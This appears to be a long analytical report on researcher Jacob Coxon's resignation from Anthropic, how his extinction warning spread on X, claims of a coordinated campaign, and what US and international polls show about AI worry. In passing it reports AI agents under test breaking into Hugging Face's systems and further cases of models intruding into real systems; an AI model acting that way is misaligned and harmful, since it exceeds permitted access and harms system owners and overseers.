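On the evening of 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that both his employers were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also saw some hope, because he thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American AI companies to agree on a pace of development, according to the Croatian translation in Dalmacija Danas' news story *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. In that attack, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

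Coxon did not claim to have uncovered anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Kasperson and colleagues expected resignations on grounds of conscience to alarm the public. Coxon's fits that description better than Hinton's because Coxon left to criticise his employer.

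Newspapers, advocates and politicians took up the story within hours. Most of the clock times below come from *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X, which argues that an existing network of advocates, rather than curious strangers, carried the message to the public. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), gives the same 18-minute gap between the newspaper story and the thread but interprets the timing as an ordinary press embargo.

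| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September, 7:46 pm | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes an exclusive story on the resignation |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By 8:19 pm | Three AI safety advocates share it with comments |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies that Coxon is correct |
| 9 September, about 11 am | Senator Bernie Sanders cites Coxon in support of his own bill |
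| 42 minutes later | Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois follows |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 13 September | Amodei tells CNN that he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees |

Hubinger, whose job is to make AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also backed Coxon. Several accounts include Joe Benton among the serving colleagues who did so, but Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Benton had announced his own departure on 2 September, so he was supporting Coxon from outside the company.

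Coxon then appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram and the celebrity news site TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, according to Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

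Some of this political activity began before Coxon resigned. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence five days earlier. On 23 July, Representative Ted Lieu had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" and cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Coxon gave these politicians someone to quote. Like Sunak in 2023, they responded to the warning and its coverage before any poll could have shown whether voters had changed their minds.

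It is harder to tell how much Coxon's thread influenced Amodei's essay, which appeared four days later. Amodei plainly had Coxon in mind when he spoke to CNN the next day. But in a passage that Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes, he says he had become convinced "over the last few months" by the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people read him more than what he thought. Coxon had also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training.

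### What 170 million views measure

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views on X by 9 September, according to Axios, and more than 150 million by the following afternoon, according to Forlini (2026). On 13 September paddo saw a count of 169 million, which then levelled off at just over 170 million. If Amuse on X is right that the post passed 123 million views within a day, nearly three-quarters of its views came in the first 24 hours.

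Some reporters treated the number of views as a number of people. A news report carried by Fortune (2026) states, "His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight." Lichtenberg correctly writes of 100 million views near the start of his article but later of 100 million accounts on X, although one account can generate several views.

Pew found that 21% of American adults ever use X, or about 57 million people. Even if all of them saw the post once, two-thirds of its 170 million views would still have to come from teenagers, people in other countries, automated accounts and repeat viewings. If the average viewer saw it three times, it reached roughly 57 million people on X worldwide. That would still be a very large audience, and it leaves out everyone who heard about Coxon from television.

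The view count also covers only one of the seven posts. Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, reproduces the opening post, with 167 million views. In it Coxon resigns, accuses the companies of gambling with people's lives and promises more thoughts below. The sentence about AI killing us all by the end of the decade comes in a later post, which has its own view count. Several reports, including Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, attach the 170 million to the extinction warning. Presumably many fewer people read as far as the warning, although Hubinger's reply and the news coverage also spread it.

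Most viewers did not like, repost or reply to the post. At 167 million views, it had 783,000 likes (about one for every 213 views), 162,000 reposts (one for every 1,030) and 19,600 replies (one for every 8,500). The views also include people who discussed the post without believing it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics of AI reflexively dismissing the warning as another attempt by the industry to scare people. Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of AI companies, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but still found his account disconcerting.

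### Earlier resignations

Lichtenberg compares Coxon with two other safety researchers who announced their resignations on X. The announcement by Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, drew 6.1 million views in May 2024. The one by Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, drew about 1 million in 48 hours in February 2026. These figures are worth rechecking because *Fortune* says its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article, although it also says an editor checked the facts.

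The figure for Sharma is an early count. Particle News, citing Forbes, reports that he had reached 1 million by the afternoon of the day he posted. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* later put the count above 7 million. The figure for Leike is harder to check. paddo gives 6 million but links to *Fortune*, so the two sources may not be independent.

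| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Early count of views | not available | 1 million the same day | over 115 million the next day |
| Latest count found | 6.1 million | over 7 million | over 170 million |
| Coxon's latest count as a multiple | 28 | 24 | |

With the later count, Coxon's lead over Sharma shrinks from 170 times to about 24 times, which is still very large. Leike and Sharma both worked on safety and held more senior jobs than Coxon. Hinton was far more famous than any of them, but there is no comparable view count for his departure. Coxon's almost unused account still beat two well-known safety researchers by a wide margin, so fame does not decide how far a warning travels.

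Fame did matter in spreading the warning. Coxon was obscure, but *The Wall Street Journal*, Hubinger, Sanders and eventually Musk passed his warning on to their own audiences. In 2014, by contrast, reporters had quoted Hawking and ignored his less famous co-authors.

Coxon's warning also differed from the earlier ones, although paddo treats all three as the same. Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* found his letter vague. Coxon named two companies and said what they were gambling with. Benton is a useful comparison. He led a safety research team, left Anthropic in late August and announced his departure six days before Coxon's thread, amid the same news. He wrote that the company had been great to him. NBC interviewed him only on 10 September,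 once Coxon had made the subject news.

### A hostile public and an alarming summer

Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, mainly because Americans had turned against the data centres that AI runs on. He cites three organisations that found opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year.

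This explanation fits the earlier resignations reasonably well, since Hinton and Leike spoke before the backlash and Sharma as it began, but it fits the summer badly. In late July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Data centres had already been unpopular for months, yet Lichtenberg himself says that the letter did not produce the political response that Coxon did. People who object to their electricity bills also do not necessarily fear extinction. The most likely connection is that many of them already resented AI companies and were glad to share an insider's accusation.

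The summer's incidents are more closely connected to what Coxon said. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he thinks the Hugging Face attack and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI dried out. Coxon, Amodei and Lieu all mentioned the attack, which is some evidence for this. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. But the employees' letter is a problem for this explanation too, because its signatories spoke within weeks of the attack, when the news was fresher than in September.

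Josh of Arc (2026), in *What the Hell Happened This Week?*, recalls that early on the Tuesday of Coxon's resignation, X users began discussing a report that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The report was exaggerated, as the agents had not solved the full problem. Even so, people who follow AI on X had spent the day marvelling at the agents and were presumably still online when Coxon posted that evening. Only hourly counts of posts could separate the effects of the two events, for example by showing that posts about extinction had already started to rise before Coxon's thread appeared at 8:04 pm.

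### Colleagues, advocates and chance

paddo attributes the reach to Coxon's colleagues. After earlier resignations, people still inside the company mostly kept quiet, but this time a serving head of research agreed in public and attached a number. paddo calls the result a preference cascade, a term borrowed from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In such a cascade, people hide an opinion because they think it unpopular, until enough others voice it that hiding no longer seems necessary.

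The claim about privacy is weak, since hundreds of academics and executives had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, and Gizmodo called Coxon's message "not-at-all breaking news". Hubinger added an admission about his own employer on the night of the resignation. No earlier case had that, so this explanation holds up better than the others when compared with the July letter. But it is unclear whether the thread was already spreading widely when he replied. The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) describes replies, including Hubinger's, arriving within minutes, while Amuse on X puts his reply 83 minutes after the thread. Nobody seems to have published the thread's view count at 9:27 pm. If it was already 20 million, the thread was spreading very fast before Hubinger replied.

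Three advocates gave the thread its first push by sharing it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project and had appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. Their help alone cannot explain the size of the response, because advocates like these routinely promote warnings like this one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had tried for years, with little success, to convince the public that the danger was urgent.

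That leaves chance, which could have a bigger role than it seems. Suppose that every view of a post leads on average to $R$ further views, because some viewers repost it, others reply, and X's ranking algorithm shows popular posts to more people. If the post starts with $v_0$ views, the total is

$$v_0 + v_0R + v_0R^2 + \dots = \frac{v_0}{1-R}$$

as long as $R$ is below 1. With 100,000 initial views and $R = 0.9$, the post ends at 1 million. With $R = 0.99$ it ends at 10 million, and with $R = 0.999$ at 100 million. These figures are invented and real posts don't spread so neatly, but the pattern is general. Near the threshold, an 11% increase in how readily a post spreads multiplies its reach by a hundred.

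Slightly angrier readers, a slightly blunter message, a useful reply and lucky timing could therefore together produce a lead of 24 or 28 times, without any cause being 24 or 28 times as strong. The same arithmetic makes the causes nearly impossible to separate afterward, since removing any one of them might have stopped the spread. Noahpinion considers the mathematics result, the Hugging Face attack and the general improvement of AI, and admits not knowing which was the cause.

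### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg describes research by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how the spread of a warning can reinforce itself. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. The more people mention a danger, the more easily others think of it and the more plausible it seems to them, so they mention it too. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. People may also repeat the claim because doubting it in public would make them look ignorant or callous, so their posts can express more belief than they privately hold.

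The process works the same way whether or not the danger is real, because other people's talk drives it. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), a blog post by a critic of the panic over Coxon, describes a false alarm. As a first-year student, the author and some friends walked into a crowded computer room late at night and announced that a virus had escaped from the computer science lab. Students tore out cables, screamed and ran from the room, and the pranksters couldn't calm them down. The same announcement would presumably have caused the same scene if a virus really had escaped, so an observer could not have told from the scene alone whether the danger was real.

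A related idea, the information cascade, shows why even careful people can be caught up in this. Suppose four readers each have a weak private opinion about whether AI could cause extinction. The first two happen to lean towards yes and say so. The third leans towards no but says yes, reasoning that two opinions outweigh one. The fourth sees three people agreeing and also gives in, although the third person's answer added no new information. Ten thousand more readers could join them, and the agreement would still rest on the first two opinions.

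Hubinger and Marks know much more about AI than most of their readers, so their endorsements of Coxon carry some weight. But they work for the same company, read the same research and talk to each other, so the two endorsements carry less weight than two independent judgements would. Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks that people inside these companies operate with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, although he believes Coxon was sincere. Talking Points Memo adds that these insiders have little expertise in the fields where they imagine the catastrophe starting.

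None of this shows that Coxon was wrong, but it does mean that his post's 170 million views add no evidence for his argument. Like the social amplification framework, the idea is also easy to apply after something has gone viral, which is a weakness. It would have fitted just as well if Sharma's letter had spread and Coxon's post had not.

### The claim of a coordinated campaign

Critics quickly argued that somebody had organised the episode. On the night of 9 September, Musk wrote that it looked staged and that he could not recall such a reception for a new account with almost no earlier activity. Tim Sweeney, head of the video game company Epic Games, called the posts and reactions choreographed. Infobae, citing Forbes, reports that neither man offered evidence.

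Some commentators looked for signs of organized backing behind the post. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), from a conservative news site, points to the *Wall Street Journal* exclusive and the three early reposts. It also cites a $20,000 scholarship that Coxon received in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds work on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic. Amuse on X lists grants that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, recommended for groups whose staff shared the thread. The strongest version of this argument is that large AI companies are behind the alarm because they want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Kayser-Bril made a similar argument about the 2023 letters from the opposite political direction.

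In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. But he argues that Coxon already believed in AI doom before he joined the industry, and then chose his moment with the help of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and counts AI among the greatest dangers. Part of this is true, since Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. But friends told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a profile republished by Hindustan Times, that he hadn't seemed likely to leave for ethical reasons, and one recalled failing to talk him out of working on pretraining.

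Coxon says he made the decision to leave by himself, then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety. He told CNN that he wrote the thread in a shared document with a friend and asked others to repost it, hoping it would go a little viral. Both Lambert and paddo note that it is normal for anyone with an announcement to brief a newspaper in advance. Lambert calls it "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and suspects that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the result.

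Coxon's claim that he worked with no third parties is harder to defend. When Fox News asked whether he had, he answered, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable summarises an investigation by the technology publication Pirate Wires, which spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which a communications firm tried to book him an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Yudkowsky. The firm may have become involved only once the thread was spreading, so this doesn't show that it had any part in the resignation or the thread. But the findings are hard to reconcile with "not at all", unless he took the question to be only about his decision to resign.

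The coordination was real but ordinary, and it explains the post's launch better than the size of the response. According to The Stanford Review, Calvin's organisation, Encode AI, gave organisational support to the employees' letter in July, which the Review presents as part of the same scheme. The letter had more than a thousand signatories and help from some of the same people, but it had much less effect than one researcher's thread. Better organisation therefore probably doesn't explain the difference.

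X's records would show how much of the first hour's spread came from the advocates' accounts and how much came from strangers or the ranking algorithm. Musk, who owns X, said it looked staged.

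## Polls before and after the warnings of September 2026

The view count on Coxon's post measures its reach, but polls are the best evidence of whether Americans became more worried. The London firm Public First began interviewing five days after the post, and at least seven national polls asked Americans about AI between mid-September and early October. Hardly any of them had asked the same question before, which makes a change in worry hard to measure.

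### One question, asked in August and September

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked since March 2026 what effect AI is having on society. In a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults said the effect was negative, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Only 11% called it positive. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came between the two polls.

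Two polls can differ by three points because they happened to reach different people. The standard error of the difference measures how far chance alone typically moves it. The Straits Times doesn't give the size of the August poll, but if it was the same as September's, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1277} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{1277}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the change was 3 points, give or take 3.8. That covers anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. If opinion had not moved at all, chance would still produce a gap this large about 12% of the time.

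The true uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters usually reach too few people in some groups, such as young men, and give their answers more weight to compensate. This weighting makes a poll more representative but less precise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 Americans that summer, which means the survey was only as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 people. Its margin of error grew from 2.7 points to 3.5. With the same design effect, the margin of error on the 3-point Reuters/Ipsos change would be 4.9 points. Ipsos published a margin of 3 points for its September poll, so that poll's design effect was probably smaller.

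The record high is not much evidence either. If Reuters and Ipsos asked the question every month from March, September's poll was the seventh and would have had about a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even if opinion had not changed.

On the other hand, polls of this size would miss a real rise of three points about two times in three. Detecting such a rise reliably would take roughly 4,100 people in each poll, before any allowance for weighting. The two polls do rule out a large rise, since even the wider interval ends at eight points.

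The polls also give a rough idea of how many people the warnings reached. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That would be about 187 million adults, more than three times as many as ever use X, although people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. If the whole three-point rise came from this group, about one in 23 of them changed their answer. Some of those may have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face rather than to warnings about it.

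### What the other polls asked

Public First interviewed 2,064 Americans for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Those add up to 63%, which the newspaper rounds up to two-thirds. A further 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report on the same poll.

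CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would "act on their own to harm people", and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the public as wanting to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 38% of those who answered were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". An October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked instead whether there was a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

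Pollsters had asked Americans about the end of humanity earlier in the year. In March, YouGov asked how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause it, without naming AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters on whether extinction from AI was likely.

| What the pollster asked about | When | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
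| Concern that a technology will end the human race | March 2026 | 41% | YouGov |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 29 May – 3 June | 27% | Jain |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Published 30 September | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| High risk of human extinction because of AI | October | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

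Differences in how easy the questions were to agree with explain these results much more simply than changes in fear, which would have had to fall by a third in the spring, more than double by mid-September and then halve within weeks. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival and also deny that extinction is likely. Quinnipiac's 73% does not look like a response to the warnings when compared with a YouGov poll from December 2025, nine months before Coxon resigned, in which 75% of Britons said they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity.

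The answers a poll offers matter as much as the question. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. The 57% is 18 points above the 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few weeks earlier. Ipsos took part in both polls, but half of the people in the earlier one were unsure or gave no answer, whereas nearly everybody in October picked a side. The rise could therefore come entirely from making undecided people choose. If nobody had changed their mind in between, about 18 of the 50 undecided points would have gone to "bad" and 31 to "good", so the undecided would have leaned towards a favourable view of AI.

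Polls by different organisations match most closely on the speed of development. In January, Fox News found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly and 33% thought it was moving at the right pace, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% and about 25% from a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research institute NORC ran on 24–28 September. If both polls had a margin of about three points, a five-point difference would be slightly more than chance usually produces. But Fox News polls voters, AP-NORC polls all adults, and the two polls were eight months apart. I would not put much weight on the comparison, and we could not use it to work out which month the change happened in.

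### Questions with a longer history

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that such data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys are done only once. Of the few series that exist, the most useful is Quinnipiac University's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, because Quinnipiac asked it both before and after the warnings.

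| Question | 2025 | 2026, before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative effect on society | not asked | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of American jobs | 73% | 79% | not yet asked |

The 11-point rise came between April 2025 and March 2026, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* puts the March sample at 1,397 adults. Between two samples of that size, chance would produce a difference of at most four or five points in 19 cases out of 20, so the earlier rise was almost certainly real. The two-point fall by September could easily be chance, but the same margin allows for a real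 rise of no more than about three points, which fits the small change that Reuters and Ipsos found.

Quinnipiac's question is an imperfect test of Coxon's warning because it is about daily life. Someone who came to fear extinction within ten years might still expect AI to be useful day to day. General worry also had little room to grow, since 80% of Americans were already very or somewhat concerned about AI in March, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. A warning could still move some of them from "somewhat" to "very".

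Other poll measures were also rising before September. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years went from 75% to 73% and then to 79% in the 2026 survey, which Gallup (2026) published before the warnings. Among adults under 30, it rose 13 points in a year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports growing concern on Pew Research Center's question about whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, last asked on 22–28 June. But caution barely changed. In late 2024, 53% of Americans said advances in AI made them feel cautious, according to MarketingProfs, and in spring 2026, 54% of adult citizens said so to YouGov (2026).

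YouGov's reports from September point to a further rise in concern. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on interviews from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its findings as a response to a week of warnings. These reports are the best support for the view that the warnings increased concern. But concern had been climbing for more than a year, and that trend would have produced similar headlines in September even if Coxon had kept his job. Separating the effect of the warnings from the trend requires several polls on each side of 8 September, to show whether concern rose faster after that date.

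### Liberals and conservatives

A national average can also obscure changes within groups. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. That year, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. If three in ten adults are liberals, their 19-point rise alone would add nearly six points to the national figure.

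The comparison spans three years, so it can't show how much of the rise followed Coxon's post. Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans existed before the post. In YouGov's March 2026 question about "a technology" ending humanity, Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%. In September and October, the difference appeared on nearly every question. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly (76% against 54%) and to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%).

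Politicians also sent the public opposite messages about AI risk. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, while Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Pritzker, a Democrat, both took up Coxon's warnings. That could explain why conservatives did not become more worried. But liberals may also have turned against AI companies as the companies' executives grew closer to Trump, in which case the warnings only gave them another reason. A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by showing Republicans and Democrats the same warning with and without Trump's reply.

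Many respondents worried about AI even though they did not trust the people running AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and almost the same share was concerned about human survival. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People may reasonably doubt that an executive will protect them and still believe him when he says his product is dangerous.

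The public's main worries also differed from the danger that Coxon described. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so by themselves. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk to jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. AI agents had broken into real systems that summer, so the public's ranking matches events at least as closely as it matches the experts' views. Without an earlier poll on the same list of risks, though, nobody can tell whether concern about hacking had risen.

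### Whether any rise will last

It is too early to know whether the warnings changed public opinion. As of early October, no repeated poll question seems to have been asked again since the warnings, and several of the best series will not have a new reading for a while. Gallup asks its question about once a year. A new Pew survey the following summer would come about nine months after Coxon's post, when a brief alarm would have passed.

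A lasting effect would be hard to detect even with a quick follow-up poll. In the experiments on political persuasion, about 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the Reuters/Ipsos rise was real and faded at that rate, 1.2 points would remain by late October, and detecting them would take around 25,000 people in each poll. A steady reading of 39% in October and November would be more informative than the size of either change alone, especially in a month without new incidents. But OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord at the end of September mean that October is not a quiet month.

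Interviewing the same people twice would help more than interviewing a larger number once. AP-NORC and the October pollsters both drew on panels whose members agree to answer surveys repeatedly. Most people give similar answers each time, so much of the chance variation cancels out. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7 (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error of the change in a poll of 1,277 people falls from 1.9 points to about 1, and a three-point rise becomes detectable. Pollsters could also see who had changed their answers and whether those people had heard the warnings.

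Pollsters should also ask how much people care. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore ranked other issues higher. If the September warnings changed anything that affects elections, the change may appear in the share of voters who name AI as a top issue before it appears in the share who think extinction is likely.

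### Americans and everyone else

Americans feel unusually negative about AI, which partly fits the idea that warnings from American researchers make people afraid of it. A survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft found that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The technology site 404 Media suggested that repeated claims by AI enthusiasts and employees, including estimates of a 10% chance of human extinction, might have affected Americans' mood. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell said that researchers could not yet explain the pattern.

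He also said that several other Western countries resembled the United States. The most anxious included the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. English is an official or everyday language in five of these, and most Dutch people speak it, as one would expect if English-language warnings had caused the anxiety. But Egypt and Palestine don't fit this pattern, and the countries share much besides a language, such as high wages that people may fear losing. The difference also predates the recent warnings. In the survey from 2019 and 2020 that Rice and Wu analysed, Americans and Britons were already less likely than average to say AI had been good for society.

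Lack of familiarity does not explain American unease either. Across the 37 countries, people who used AI more often tended to trust it more and to be more optimistic about its future. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, only 27% of Americans said they had never used AI, and more than half expected it to do them harm.

Politico's September poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries, so it should allow a better comparison, but 72news.ru seems to have mislabelled the results. It gives 47.7% as the share of Americans who see a risk from AI, but that matches the 48% who wanted a pause in development, not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. If the other figures are also about a pause, support was 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France and 45.1% in Germany. In that case, Americans, who had the most coverage of Coxon, were no keener on a pause than the British or the French.

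To test the effect of the warnings by comparing countries, researchers would need to know what share of people in each country had heard a warning, whether they had heard it from a researcher, a politician or a friend, and how local newspapers and leaders had responded. They would also need to ask the same question about concern before and after the warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people in one country heard the warnings and concern there rose from 40% to 46%, while in another country 15% heard them and concern rose from 30% to 33%. Exposure was 45 points higher in the first country and concern rose three points more, so hearing a warning would make a person about seven percentage points more likely to be concerned.

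If each of the four polls had 1,000 people, the margin of error on that three-point difference would be about six points. Two countries are therefore far too few, but 37 might be enough if they differed widely in exposure. The Gallup and Microsoft survey could be the baseline for such a study if its interviews took place before September 2026 and a later survey repeats its questions word for word.
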